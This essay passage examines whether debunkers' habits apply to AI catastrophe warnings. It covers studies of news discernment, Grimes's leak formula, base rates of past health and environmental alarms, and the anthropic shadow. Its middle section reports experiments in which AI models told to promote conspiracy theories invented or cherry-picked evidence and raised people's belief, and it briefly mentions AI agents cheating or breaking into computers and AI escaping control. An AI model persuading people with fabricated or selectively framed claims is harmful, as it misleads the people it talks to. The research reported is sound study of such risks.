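Most people probably didn't need the extra suspicion. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries had judged true and false news. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so Pfänder and Altay see more room for improvement in getting people to accept true news. The tendency to disbelieve was much stronger for news that favoured the opposing political side. A debunker who dislikes the people warning about AI should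 watch for the same tendency.

Open-mindedness may not protect against indiscriminate scepticism. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (2025) reports that students who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, which includes a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, gave lower ratings to true and false news alike.

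Whether extra suspicion makes people more accurate depends on how often the claims they judge are true. Most of the news that people come across is true, so a reader who doubts all of it will make more mistakes. But a debunker who becomes stricter about doomsday dates will make fewer, because most of those dates are false, even without getting any better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones.

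### Arguments that work in both directions

AI can now do some of the debunker's work of persuading people. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in the journal Science that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about a fifth on average. It did not reduce belief in real conspiracies. Most studies of debunking lack this check, which would have shown if the AI argued people out of true beliefs too.

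The AI in those conversations was told to debunk. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the researchers also told AI models to argue for the theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI and rated it again. In the first experiment, the average starting belief was 55. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory.

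One participant in the second experiment initially rated their belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour at 49. After the AI invented evidence for the theory, the rating rose to 99. Another conversation, which corrected the falsehoods, brought it down to 10. On average, too, such corrections left people believing less than they had at the start. In the first experiment, debunking conspiracy theories moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting them moved 7% that far.

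In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate claims. Debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, but promotion raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. In the rest, it still persuaded some people by choosing true facts that seemed to support the theory and leaving out the context. A list of failed apocalypses, or of ignored warnings, can mislead in the same way even if every item is accurate.

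The last experiment used four of the most advanced models of the time. Three promoted conspiracy theories very effectively. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote them and lowered belief by 14 points instead. So AI companies can build models that favour the truth in such conversations, but many of their models did not.

These results are a reason for caution after reading a convincing essay on either side of the AI catastrophe debate. If a skilled arguer could have persuaded the reader of either conclusion, feeling convinced is barely evidence for one over the other (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The participants could not rely on their own sense of which arguments were good. Of the theories they named, a fact-check rated 91% false and only 2% true. A person who rejected every claim without listening would have ended up with more accurate beliefs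 than most of them, but only because the researchers had asked for conspiracy theories.

### Grimes's model of how long a secret lasts

Debunkers often say that if a conspiracy theory were true, somebody would have talked by now. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a formula. Let N be the number of people who know the secret and p the chance that any one of them gives it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Then

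φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

is the chance that at least one of them does so within a year, and

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, where e is about 2.718.

To estimate p, Grimes took three real secrets that had come out and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. They were the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme PRISM, the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service deceived Black men in Alabama about their syphilis and left them without effective treatment.

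| Secret | People counted | Years until it came out | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes wanted to favour the conspirators, so he counted whole workforces and used the lowest of the three rates. He applied this method to the theory that NASA faked the Moon landings. NASA's workforce peaked at 411,000 people in 1965. The chance that any one employee keeps quiet for a year is 0.99999591, so the chance that all of them do is that number raised to the power 411,000, or about 0.19. That makes φ about 0.81. After 3.68 years, φt is about 3, so e^(−φt) is about 0.05 and L reaches 95%. A hoax that began in 1969 would very probably have come out by 1973.

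Readers found a mistake within days. Grimes had also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die, and in his curves for these, the chance that the secret had already come out fell over time. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a reader who signs as nmrqip compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) that March. The Moon calculation did not change, because it assumes a constant number of people.

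But the formula for a constant number has a flaw too. Since φ is a probability, it can never exceed 1, so even a billion conspirators would need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The formula for L should use the average number of leaks per year, N × p, which has no upper limit. For small groups the two are nearly equal. For the Moon hoax the average is about 1.7 leaks a year, and the chance of exposure reaches 95% in less than two years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) shows the effect of the flaw, because it converts the same leak rate to weeks. It finds that a conspiracy of 886,640 drug-company employees would reach 95% in 45 weeks. If Grimes had counted in years, the result would have been about three years. Both mistakes understate the chance of exposure, so correcting them strengthens his case against the Moon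 hoax.

His estimate of p is a bigger problem. The highest of his three rates is 60 times the lowest, which makes a large difference for secrets of moderate size. By his formula, a secret shared by a thousand people has a 4% chance of coming out within ten years at the lowest rate and an 89% chance at the highest. Grimes nevertheless wrote that conspiracies of a thousand or more people quickly become untenable. He could say so partly because he allowed only a 5% chance of exposure when he calculated how many people could keep a secret.

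Grimes's sample also contains only secrets that came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging toupees by the ones you notice, which are bound to be the bad ones. Skepchick is a sceptics' website, and the writer agrees with Grimes that large conspiracies tend to come out. Rejecting a weak argument for a conclusion you accept is good evidence that you can tell good arguments from bad ones, since someone who merely disliked conspiracy theories would have welcomed the formula.

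The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes the most thorough attack on Grimes's argument in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022). He doubts that all 411,000 people at NASA would have had to know about a fake Moon landing, and suggests that a few hundred might have been enough. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a plot involving 300 people would have only a 6% chance of exposure in fifty years. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Grimes also counted whole workforces for the real scandals. If only one employee in a hundred knew in every case, the true leak rate per person who knew would be a hundred times higher, which would cancel out the effect of the smaller numbers. Hagen's objection works only if a fake Moon landing would have involved a smaller share of the staff than the real scandals did, which is possible but not obvious.

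Hagen also points out that a leak often fails to expose anything. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, revealed that the company was helping the National Security Agency collect vast amounts of data, and little happened. Two of the agency's own employees also spoke out, but the public took notice only when Snowden produced documents. Hagen counts forty years of secrecy in the Tuskegee case because the doctors deceived their patients from 1932, while Grimes counts twenty-five, starting from the arrival of penicillin. Under the formula, a secret of that size has about a one in three chance of lasting forty years, so this precedent alone doesn't refute the model, although Hagen thinks it does.

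The argument that somebody would have talked therefore works well against theories that need hundreds of thousands of people to keep quiet, and much less well against smaller ones. It has no force against Hinton's prediction, which involves no secret. If N is zero, φ is zero, and L stays at zero however long one waits. There would be no leak whether or not an AI catastrophe is coming, so the absence of one isn't evidence against it. A debunker can use the argument only against additional claims, such as that a company has secretly built a superintelligence, or that thousands of AI researchers are pretending to be worried.

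### Past events and future machines

Hagen remarks that a scientific consensus can be wrong without any conspiracy to maintain it. Both people who expect an AI catastrophe and people who don't can likewise be honestly mistaken. A debunker used to exposing frauds has to find honest mistakes instead, in arguments about machines that nobody has built.

Past events usually leave traces. A faked Moon landing would have left film sets, payments and witnesses, so an investigator who looks hard and finds none of these has strong evidence that the landing was not faked. Conspiracy theories about recent events are harder to check because neither side has all the evidence yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends AI debunking to these theories. But even a recent event has already happened, and more evidence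 about it will probably turn up.

Morrison could refute the Nibiru forecast because it required a large planet to be approaching already. A debunker needs a claim to have visible consequences now, whether it concerns the past or the future. The predictions that AI will become very capable and that AI systems will act against their makers' wishes both have such consequences. The prediction that a future system will escape control permanently has far fewer.

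Several of Morrison's habits are still useful. A debunker who traces claims to their source will catch errors in writing about AI as easily as in writing about planets. McCluskey did this when he caught Clarke and Eddy overstating how many experts expected an intelligence explosion. Another useful habit is asking for a mechanism. "AI will kill everyone" is too vague to examine, but Hinton's suggestion that a system might adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing an assigned one is specific enough for engineers to look for small examples. A missing mechanism is a reason for doubt, though a weaker one for a future technology than for a supposed past event. Rutherford, for example, saw no way to produce a nuclear chain reaction, but others later produced one.

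Debunkers are also right to notice when a predicted date moves. Lieder had no new evidence when she moved hers. Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology should count against him too. But a forecaster who never changed a date would be ignoring the evidence. To judge whether a change reflects evidence, a debunker can check whether the forecaster gave a reason for it. A debunker can also check whether the forecaster's dates sometimes move earlier, since doomsday prophets usually just postpone theirs after a prediction fails.

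Treating missing traces as disproof is the debunking habit that transfers worst to forecasting. Astronomers' failure to see Nibiru could lower someone's estimate that it exists from an even chance to about one in a thousand. But if someone gives a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2040, the lack of one by 2026 is almost equally likely whether or not one will happen by 2040. Smaller disasters might come first, in which case their absence would be some evidence against a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real danger would have had a 30% chance of causing an unmistakable disaster by now, and that no such disaster would happen otherwise. The absence of one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and lowers the 5% to about 3.6%, a much smaller drop than in the Nibiru case.

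An ordinary explanation is also less reassuring when the subject is AI. Once Morrison had shown that the bright spot near the Sun was lens flare, nobody had any reason to fear it. LeCun explains the attack on Hugging Face by badly designed sandboxes, which is just as ordinary, but ordinary engineering mistakes can cause disasters. Badly designed seals destroyed Challenger. A debunker who dismisses an AI incident as "only a bug" is applying a rule from a subject in which an ordinary explanation removes the reason for fear.

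### When practice makes judgement reliable

Experienced debunkers may feel that they can recognise a bogus warning at once. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters' successful hunches, examined when such feelings deserve trust. They agreed that the subject must be regular enough for the same signs to mean the same thing each time, and that the person must have had long practice with feedback on which judgements were right. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts generally do not. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

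Kahneman and Klein also observed that people can be expert in one part of their job and not in another. An auditor may be excellent at checking a company's accounts but much worse at sensing fraud, and may not notice where their expertise ends. If expertise can fail to carry over within one job, a debunker shouldn't assume that it carries over from exposing faked photographs to predicting how future machines will behave.

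A few minutes of feedback evidently isn't enough to build much skill even at judging headlines. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023), some of the 282 participants practised telling true headlines from fake ones and got feedback on their answers. Seabrooke and colleagues later reported no detectable difference between the groups in how well they told the two apart afterwards. They also describe an experiment by Leder and colleagues in which 2,558 people played the game Bad News, some with added feedback exercises. Only the players who did the exercises got better at telling true from false, and only by 0.06 standard deviations. Players also became more suspicious of all headlines, but the exercises seem to have limited this, since the rise was 0.16 standard deviations with them and 0.35 without.

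Professional debunkers get far more practice than this, and for some tasks they get excellent feedback. Someone who suspects lens flare can move the camera and see whether the spot moves. Someone who says a doomsday date is false only has to wait for it. But nearly all of this feedback is about false claims, so debunkers learn what a bogus warning looks like and very little about what a true one looks like before the disaster. They need to know both to tell them apart, because true warnings may also have had moving dates, eccentric supporters and excited newspaper coverage.

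Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Nobody has had an earlier case from which to learn the signs, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to learn from it. This applies to AI researchers too, so Hinton's and LeCun's gut feelings about extinction don't deserve the trust that people rightly place in their judgement of neural networks.

Debunkers can get feedback on smaller questions about AI, often within months. They can predict whether an alarming report about an AI agent will hold up once investigators publish the logs, or whether a company's fix will still contain its next model, and then count how often they were right.

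## How often alarming claims have come true

People ask debunkers about Nibiru and miracle cures, and hardly ever about asbestos, so debunkers don't see a random sample of warnings. Their impression that alarming claims are nearly always false may be right only about the claims that reach them. In his CSIS essay, Lewis makes the broader claim that the panics before AI all proved wrong. Researchers can test a claim like that by counting how many past alarms came true.

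Three studies have checked how often warnings came true. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as false alarms. *True Warnings and False Alarms* (Mazur, 2004) judged 18 of 31 health warnings valid. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) found that none of 26 environmental alarms had been accurate. Taken as base rates, these results would mean that 5%, 42% or 100% of warnings are false. They differ so much because the researchers collected different kinds of warning and demanded different kinds of proof.

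### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a report on 14 hazards, including asbestos and radiation, where people had ignored early warnings. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of governments acting against dangers that weren't real, but received none they could use. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for such examples by searching the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction, 28 of which they credit at least partly to the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. They first reported their verdicts on these cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

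They count a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if the authorities suspected a risk and acted against it, and later evidence shows with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence means a probability of at least 67%. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones |
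| No regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but apparently through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. American regulators stopped approving new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, but later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided on extra maize planting because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but caused far less damage than it had the year before.

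The remaining false alarm was the most harmful. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every known new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Officials then knew of 107 cases, including six deaths.

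Hansen and Tickner don't think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time. If a disease could kill millions, a warning with a 10% chance of being true may well justify a vaccination campaign, even though nine in ten such campaigns will prove unnecessary. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested a cheaper precaution: making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought that distributing it would then take too long.

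Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt by Hansen and his colleagues to count, but objects that their criteria class unproven risks as "real". He says they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations, some of them ambiguous, as known causes. In one case, one reason they gave for calling the risk real was that a company had contaminated its own product, which shows that the company was careless but not that anybody was in danger.

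Cox's objection is strong because the standards are unequal. A case counts as a real risk if there is a hazard and people are exposed to it, with no stated minimum for how much harm results. To count as a false alarm, a case requires high confidence that the suspected risk is absent, which is hard to establish about anything. If every unclear case and every unregulated one turned out to be a false alarm, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, more than half of the 88 cases. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but remain confident that few are false alarms.

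Even if Hansen and Tickner sorted every case correctly, 4 in 88 would not be a base rate for warnings in general, because the list included only warnings that critics had called false alarms. The count is better evidence about how reliable those critics are. On Hansen and Tickner's verdicts, people who set out to expose needless regulation picked a real danger in 28 of the 88 cases, about a third. Cox would put that figure lower, but it suggests that debunkers who write about health and the environment, where many warnings are true, make far more mistakes than debunkers who write about doomsday dates.

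The definition also leaves out false alarms that led to no regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, and health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classify the scare as an "unregulated alarm". Yet many British parents refused the vaccine out of fear. Leaving this case out makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but an estimate of how often warnings are false has to include it.

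Hansen and Tickner go too far in concluding that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers. The European Environment Agency chose the 14 hazards in its 2001 report because they had been ignored, so comparing their number with the four false alarms can't show which mistake is more common.

### Thirty-one health warnings

Allan Mazur, a sociologist, had a better sample than Clarke and Eddy, who had started mainly from disasters. In 1977 Edward Lawless had published more than 40 case studies of technologies that had alarmed the public, chosen to represent the technical worries then in the news. Mazur dropped those that involved no serious threat to human health, such as the corn blight and a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine. The remaining 31 included thalidomide, asbestos, fluoridated water, contraceptive pills, mercury in tuna and injuries on artificial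 turf. Lawless had chosen the cases when the outcomes of many were still unknown, so he could hardly have favoured true warnings or false ones.

Mazur generally relied on the current position of authoritative bodies, such as the US National Academy of Sciences, to decide which warnings were true. He did not treat a question as open just because some experts dissented, since one can find an expert to defend almost any warning with enough searching. He was therefore more willing than Hansen and Tickner to call a warning false. For example, he regarded it as settled that silicone breast implants don't cause degenerative disease, while they listed implants among the unclear cases nine years later.

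When the evidence was inconclusive, Mazur followed the regulators. Nobody knows whether very low doses of X-rays do any harm, but regulators think people should avoid unnecessary exposure, so he counted the early warnings as valid. A sceptic could fairly object that the regulators' caution doesn't prove the warnings were right.

Of the 31 warnings Lawless examined, 18 (58%) were valid, so a debunker who rejected them all would have been wrong more often than right. Even if Lawless had drawn the cases at random, a sample this small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to about 75%. The low end of that range is still far from "nearly always false".

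Mazur also asked whether people could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the start. He suspected that true warnings would more often come from reputable scientists working in the ordinary way, and they did. Warnings about the X-ray machines used in shoe shops to check the fit of shoes rested on widely accepted evidence that high doses of radiation cause cancer. The early warnings about fluoridation came from politically active laypeople in Wisconsin who objected to "rat poison" in the water. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in the magazine *Resources*, reports that alarms were more often false when the news came from a government agent or a citizens' group, and when other health threats were already in the news.

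Warnings that journalists or campaigners hyped were as likely to be valid as those that got routine treatment, although he had expected exaggerated news coverage to be another sign of a false alarm. On this evidence, sceptics are wrong to count excited headlines against a warning, as they often do.

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that turned many Americans against the insecticide DDT, is one of the most famous warnings in the sample. It had neither of the other signs of a true warning, which shows how unreliable those signs can be. Carson had scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her readers still remembered a recent alarm about contaminated cranberries, which Mazur considers false, and a true one about thalidomide.

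Warnings about AI have only some of Mazur's marks. Hinton and Bengio are eminent scientists, but their predictions of extinction are not research findings in the way that the link between radiation and cancer was. Yudkowsky looks more like the citizen campaigner. Reports that AI agents cheat or break into other computers come closer to what Mazur had in mind, because they often come from researchers who examined records of what the agents did. But none of the 31 warnings was about human extinction, so the 58% can't be used as a starting estimate for it.

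### Twenty-six environmental alarms

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, looked at how similar alarms had ended in order to predict how the alarm about global warming would end. They searched the literature and asked experts for examples, and received 71 suggestions. They kept the 26 that forecast a human catastrophe from people's effects on the physical environment, had the backing of experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. The list runs from Malthus's 1798 prediction of famine to fears about mobile phone masts in 2008.

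Green and Armstrong rated each forecast on a scale where +1 meant accurate, 0 meant little or no effect, and −1 meant things went in the opposite direction. None got +1. Governments acted on 23 of the alarms, and they judged that the action did harm in 20 cases and good in none.

The full list undermines the result. It appears in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*. It includes lung disease from asbestos, brain damage from lead in petrol, and the health effects of second-hand smoke, all of which are real. It also includes listeria in cheese and salmonella in eggs, which are hard to describe as catastrophes caused by people's effects on the physical environment. Armstrong and colleagues called their findings preliminary in 2011, but *Forecasting global climate change*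 (2015) still reports that all 26 forecasts were wrong.

The statistician Andrew Gelman found Green and Armstrong's general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, he checked the two cases he knew something about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and that researchers believe causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong scored the radon warning −1, which on their scale would mean that radon saves lives. Some people believe this, but Gelman considers it a minority view. They also scored the warning that electrical wiring causes cancer −1. Gelman thought it should get 0, because the consensus is that wiring has no effect either way.

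Gelman also doubted that people could learn much about global warming from such cases. Radon can kill only a limited number of people, while the feared effects of warming include the flooding of whole cities. The same problem applies to using the list to judge warnings of human extinction.

Green and Armstrong's wording may also have led experts to name too many false alarms. They asked for past cases of "widespread alarm" over predicted harm, and people tend to reserve the word "alarm" for warnings that didn't come true, remembering the others as dangers.

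Armstrong's forecast about warming has done badly so far. In 2007 he offered the former vice-president Al Gore a ten-year bet that predicting no change in global temperature would prove more accurate than predicting a rise. Gore declined. Armstrong told the committee that he would have been "almost certain" to win over a hundred years. By 2024 the world was more than half a degree Celsius warmer than in 2007.

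### One warning, several verdicts

Many warnings appear on more than one list. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur's book as the source for seven of their 88 alleged false alarms, and they accepted none of the seven as false alarms. They classify the cranberry scare, which Mazur considers false, as unclear. They disagree with Green and Armstrong much more often.

| Warning | Hansen and Tickner | Green and Armstrong |
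|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | Real | Not accurate |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Real | Not accurate |
| DDT | Real | Not accurate |
| Radon and lung cancer | Real | Not accurate |
| Mercury in fish | Real | Not accurate |
| Mad cow disease | Unclear | Not accurate |
| Electromagnetic fields and cancer | Unclear | Not accurate |
| Fluoridated water | No regulation | Not accurate |
| Childhood vaccines and autism | No regulation | Not accurate |

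Verdicts on DDT conflict partly because Rachel Carson warned about several things at once, and her warning looks true or doubtful depending on which part is scored. Armstrong and colleagues score only the claim that DDT causes cancer in people. They say that nobody has found any harmful effect on humans, and that millions have died of diseases carried by mosquitoes, which DDT kills. But as the Rachel Carson Landmark Alliance's *Pesticide Misinformation and the Public* points out, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as a probable human carcinogen in 2015. The classification describes how good the evidence is, not how many cancers DDT causes, so the claim now looks plausible but is still unproved. Carson's warning about wildlife has held up much better. DDT thinned the eggshells of eagles and falcons, whose numbers recovered after the United States banned it in 1972.

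People disagree about whether acid rain did enough damage for the alarm to count as true. A US government research programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known harm, but that the pollution had damaged some very sensitive ones, especially high-elevation spruce and fir forests in the eastern states. It said the damage might spread if the pollution continued. Hansen and Tickner call the risk real because of the damaged forests. Someone who remembers predictions that forests would die everywhere can call the alarm false based on the same report.

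A warning can also be right about a danger and badly wrong about its size. In 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. Some researchers' worst-case estimates exceeded 100,000 deaths, but fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of it. Ignoring the warning would still have been a mistake, because infected meat would have stayed on sale. Hinton could similarly be right that AI can cause large-scale harm but wrong about extinction.

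### Swine flu, Y2K and the ozone layer

Green and Armstrong compared each forecast with what happened after governments had acted on most of them, which makes a warning that prevented harm look like a mistaken one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 out of 100 warnings are about real dangers and that action prevents the harm in 24 of those cases. Someone who counts the 16 remaining disasters will conclude that 16% of the warnings were true, when 40% were.

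Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. Checking this requires knowing what happened where people did little. Vaccination doesn't explain why the feared 1976 swine flu pandemic never happened, because four in five Americans never received the vaccine and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

The Y2K warnings are harder to judge. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people predicted power cuts, bank failures and a world recession. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on finding and correcting the faults, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The fault was real, though, and did harm where nobody had corrected it. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate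 of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Italy and Russia began preparing for Y2K late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet they had no serious breakdowns either. Many small businesses did almost nothing and were fine. The economist John Quiggin argued from comparisons like these that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. The comparisons can't show that all the work was wasted, because countries that did little often used software that American companies had already corrected, and some depended less on computers. The fault was real, but the predictions of general collapse were exaggerated. If they had been right, the badly prepared should have suffered much more than the well prepared, and they didn't.

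The ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light from the Sun, is the best example of an averted disaster. The European Environment Agency dates the warning to 1974, when two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that gases called CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Since all countries share the same atmosphere, we can compare different periods but not different countries. For more than ten years after the warning, the world did little, though some countries banned CFCs in spray cans. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third.

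Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of CFCs, and the amount in the atmosphere later began to fall. Around 2012 it started falling more slowly than it should have. Scientists traced much of the slowdown to factories in eastern China that were using a banned CFC to make insulating foam. After the authorities cracked down, emissions dropped again, which shows that the agreement had kept them low. Scientists have to use computer models to estimate what would have happened without it. In 2009 a team led by NASA calculated that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065. The exact figure may be wrong, but the Antarctic measurements and the chemistry do not depend on the model.

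If ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, some people will say there was never any danger and others will credit the safety work. For smaller harms, one could test whether precautions helped by comparing AI systems whose makers took them with systems whose makers took few. The risk of extinction, like damage to the ozone layer, is shared by everyone. A single careless developer could endanger everyone, so there would be no separate group to compare.

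### Warnings that came true and stopped bothering people

Some warnings look false today because people have stopped minding what happened. *The Doomers Were Right* (algon33, 2025) argues that many of the stock examples of silly fears came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses did lead to revolution, writing did make people worse at memorising poetry, and easier divorce did increase divorce. algon33 accepts that most of these changes were good on balance and that the warnings got many details wrong, but argues that people who cite them as failed predictions are really saying that they like the result.

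The argument relies on examples that algon33 picked, which is also the weakness of the lists of false alarms it argues against. Some of the verdicts are generous. For example, algon33 claims, without giving evidence, that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, and also credits predictions that were only partly right. If someone predicted that coffee houses would destroy society, and the coffee houses only helped some rebels to meet, most people would call the prediction wrong.

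Anyone who counts how many warnings came true has to decide whose values to judge them by. A hand-loom weaver who warned that the new machines would bring ruin was right about weavers, but a historian of technology might list the warning as a false alarm because later generations got cheap clothes.

Nobody could get used to human extinction, so this argument is no defence of a failed prediction of it. The argument applies better to a gradual loss of human control. Each generation might hand a few more decisions to AI systems and see nothing wrong, although people today would consider the result a catastrophe. Someone looking back might well dismiss today's warnings as mistaken, like the fear of coffee houses.

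### The missing dataset

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a dataset of technology warnings and thought $20,000 would pay for it, but nobody seems to have built it. Pessimists Archive collects clippings but doesn't score them, and they cover only inventions that turned out well.

Mazur's study is the closest to what the forum writer wanted, but it covers only health, stops in 1971 and has too few cases to test many signs at once. A researcher could extend it by collecting every warning about a technology that certain newspapers printed in certain years, and recording what harm each predicted, how bad and how soon it would be, who gave the warning and on what evidence. Other people, who had not seen the notes on source and evidence, would then find out what happened and what anyone had done to prevent it. Also recording whether the technology's builders had thought it dangerous,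 as the forum writer proposed, would give people who cite Hinton's warning some evidence of how much weight it deserves.

Some warnings would be hard to score even then. In 1986 Eric Drexler, the leading promoter of nanotechnology, warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world. Campaigners were still asking for strict international controls about twenty years later. Drexler's followers were wrong to expect such machines soon. They have proved far harder to build, and nobody has come close, so nobody has tested whether they would be dangerous. The dataset would need a separate category for technologies that have not arrived, because otherwise every delay would count as evidence of safety.

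## What past survival can show about extinction

People have predicted human extinction many times and been wrong every time. Sceptics often treat this record as strong evidence that predictions of extinction from AI are probably wrong too. The usual reply is that nobody could have observed any other record, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to observe it.

The reply proves less than it seems to, because past survival can be evidence of safety even when nobody could have lived to observe the alternative. Someone who has eaten the same kind of wild mushroom every week for ten years is right to think it safe, even though they could not have lived to learn that it was deadly. They would be wrong to feel as safe about a kind they first picked this morning.

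Even if survival counts as evidence, a run of failed extinction predictions can show only that such predictions are not usually right. It can hardly distinguish predictions with a 1% chance of coming true from those with no chance. Suppose people have made twenty serious predictions of extinction. If each had had a 50% chance of coming true, humanity would have had about one chance in a million of surviving them all. At 10% each, the chance of survival would have been 12%, and at 1% each, 82%.

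### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that survivors underestimate the dangers that could have killed them. Their example is a volcanic eruption as large as the one at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to around a thousand people. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it.

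If the volcano erupts on 500 of a thousand planets like Earth, and people survive on 50 of those, then 550 planets are inhabited, including the 500 with no eruption. Only 50 of the 550, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The real chance of an eruption, 50%, is therefore 5.5 times the rate that survivors find in their own records. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already used these figures to argue that Earth's past is a poor guide to how often catastrophes strike other habitable planets.

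The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier. If nobody can survive it, no inhabited planet has one in its history, however common the event is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates of such events based on history. They call the histories that nobody can observe the "anthropic shadow", where "anthropic" means related to the existence of observers.

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerator experiments would not destroy the world, because cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for about 4.5 billion years and the Earth and Moon were still here. Ćirković and colleagues think the Earth's survival is no reassurance, because if it had been destroyed we would not be here to notice. They prefer the method that Max Tegmark and Bostrom used in *How unlikely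 is a doomsday catastrophe?*. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom infer that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years. The shadow also matters less when scientists have other evidence, such as telescope surveys of asteroids.

### Thomas's case against it

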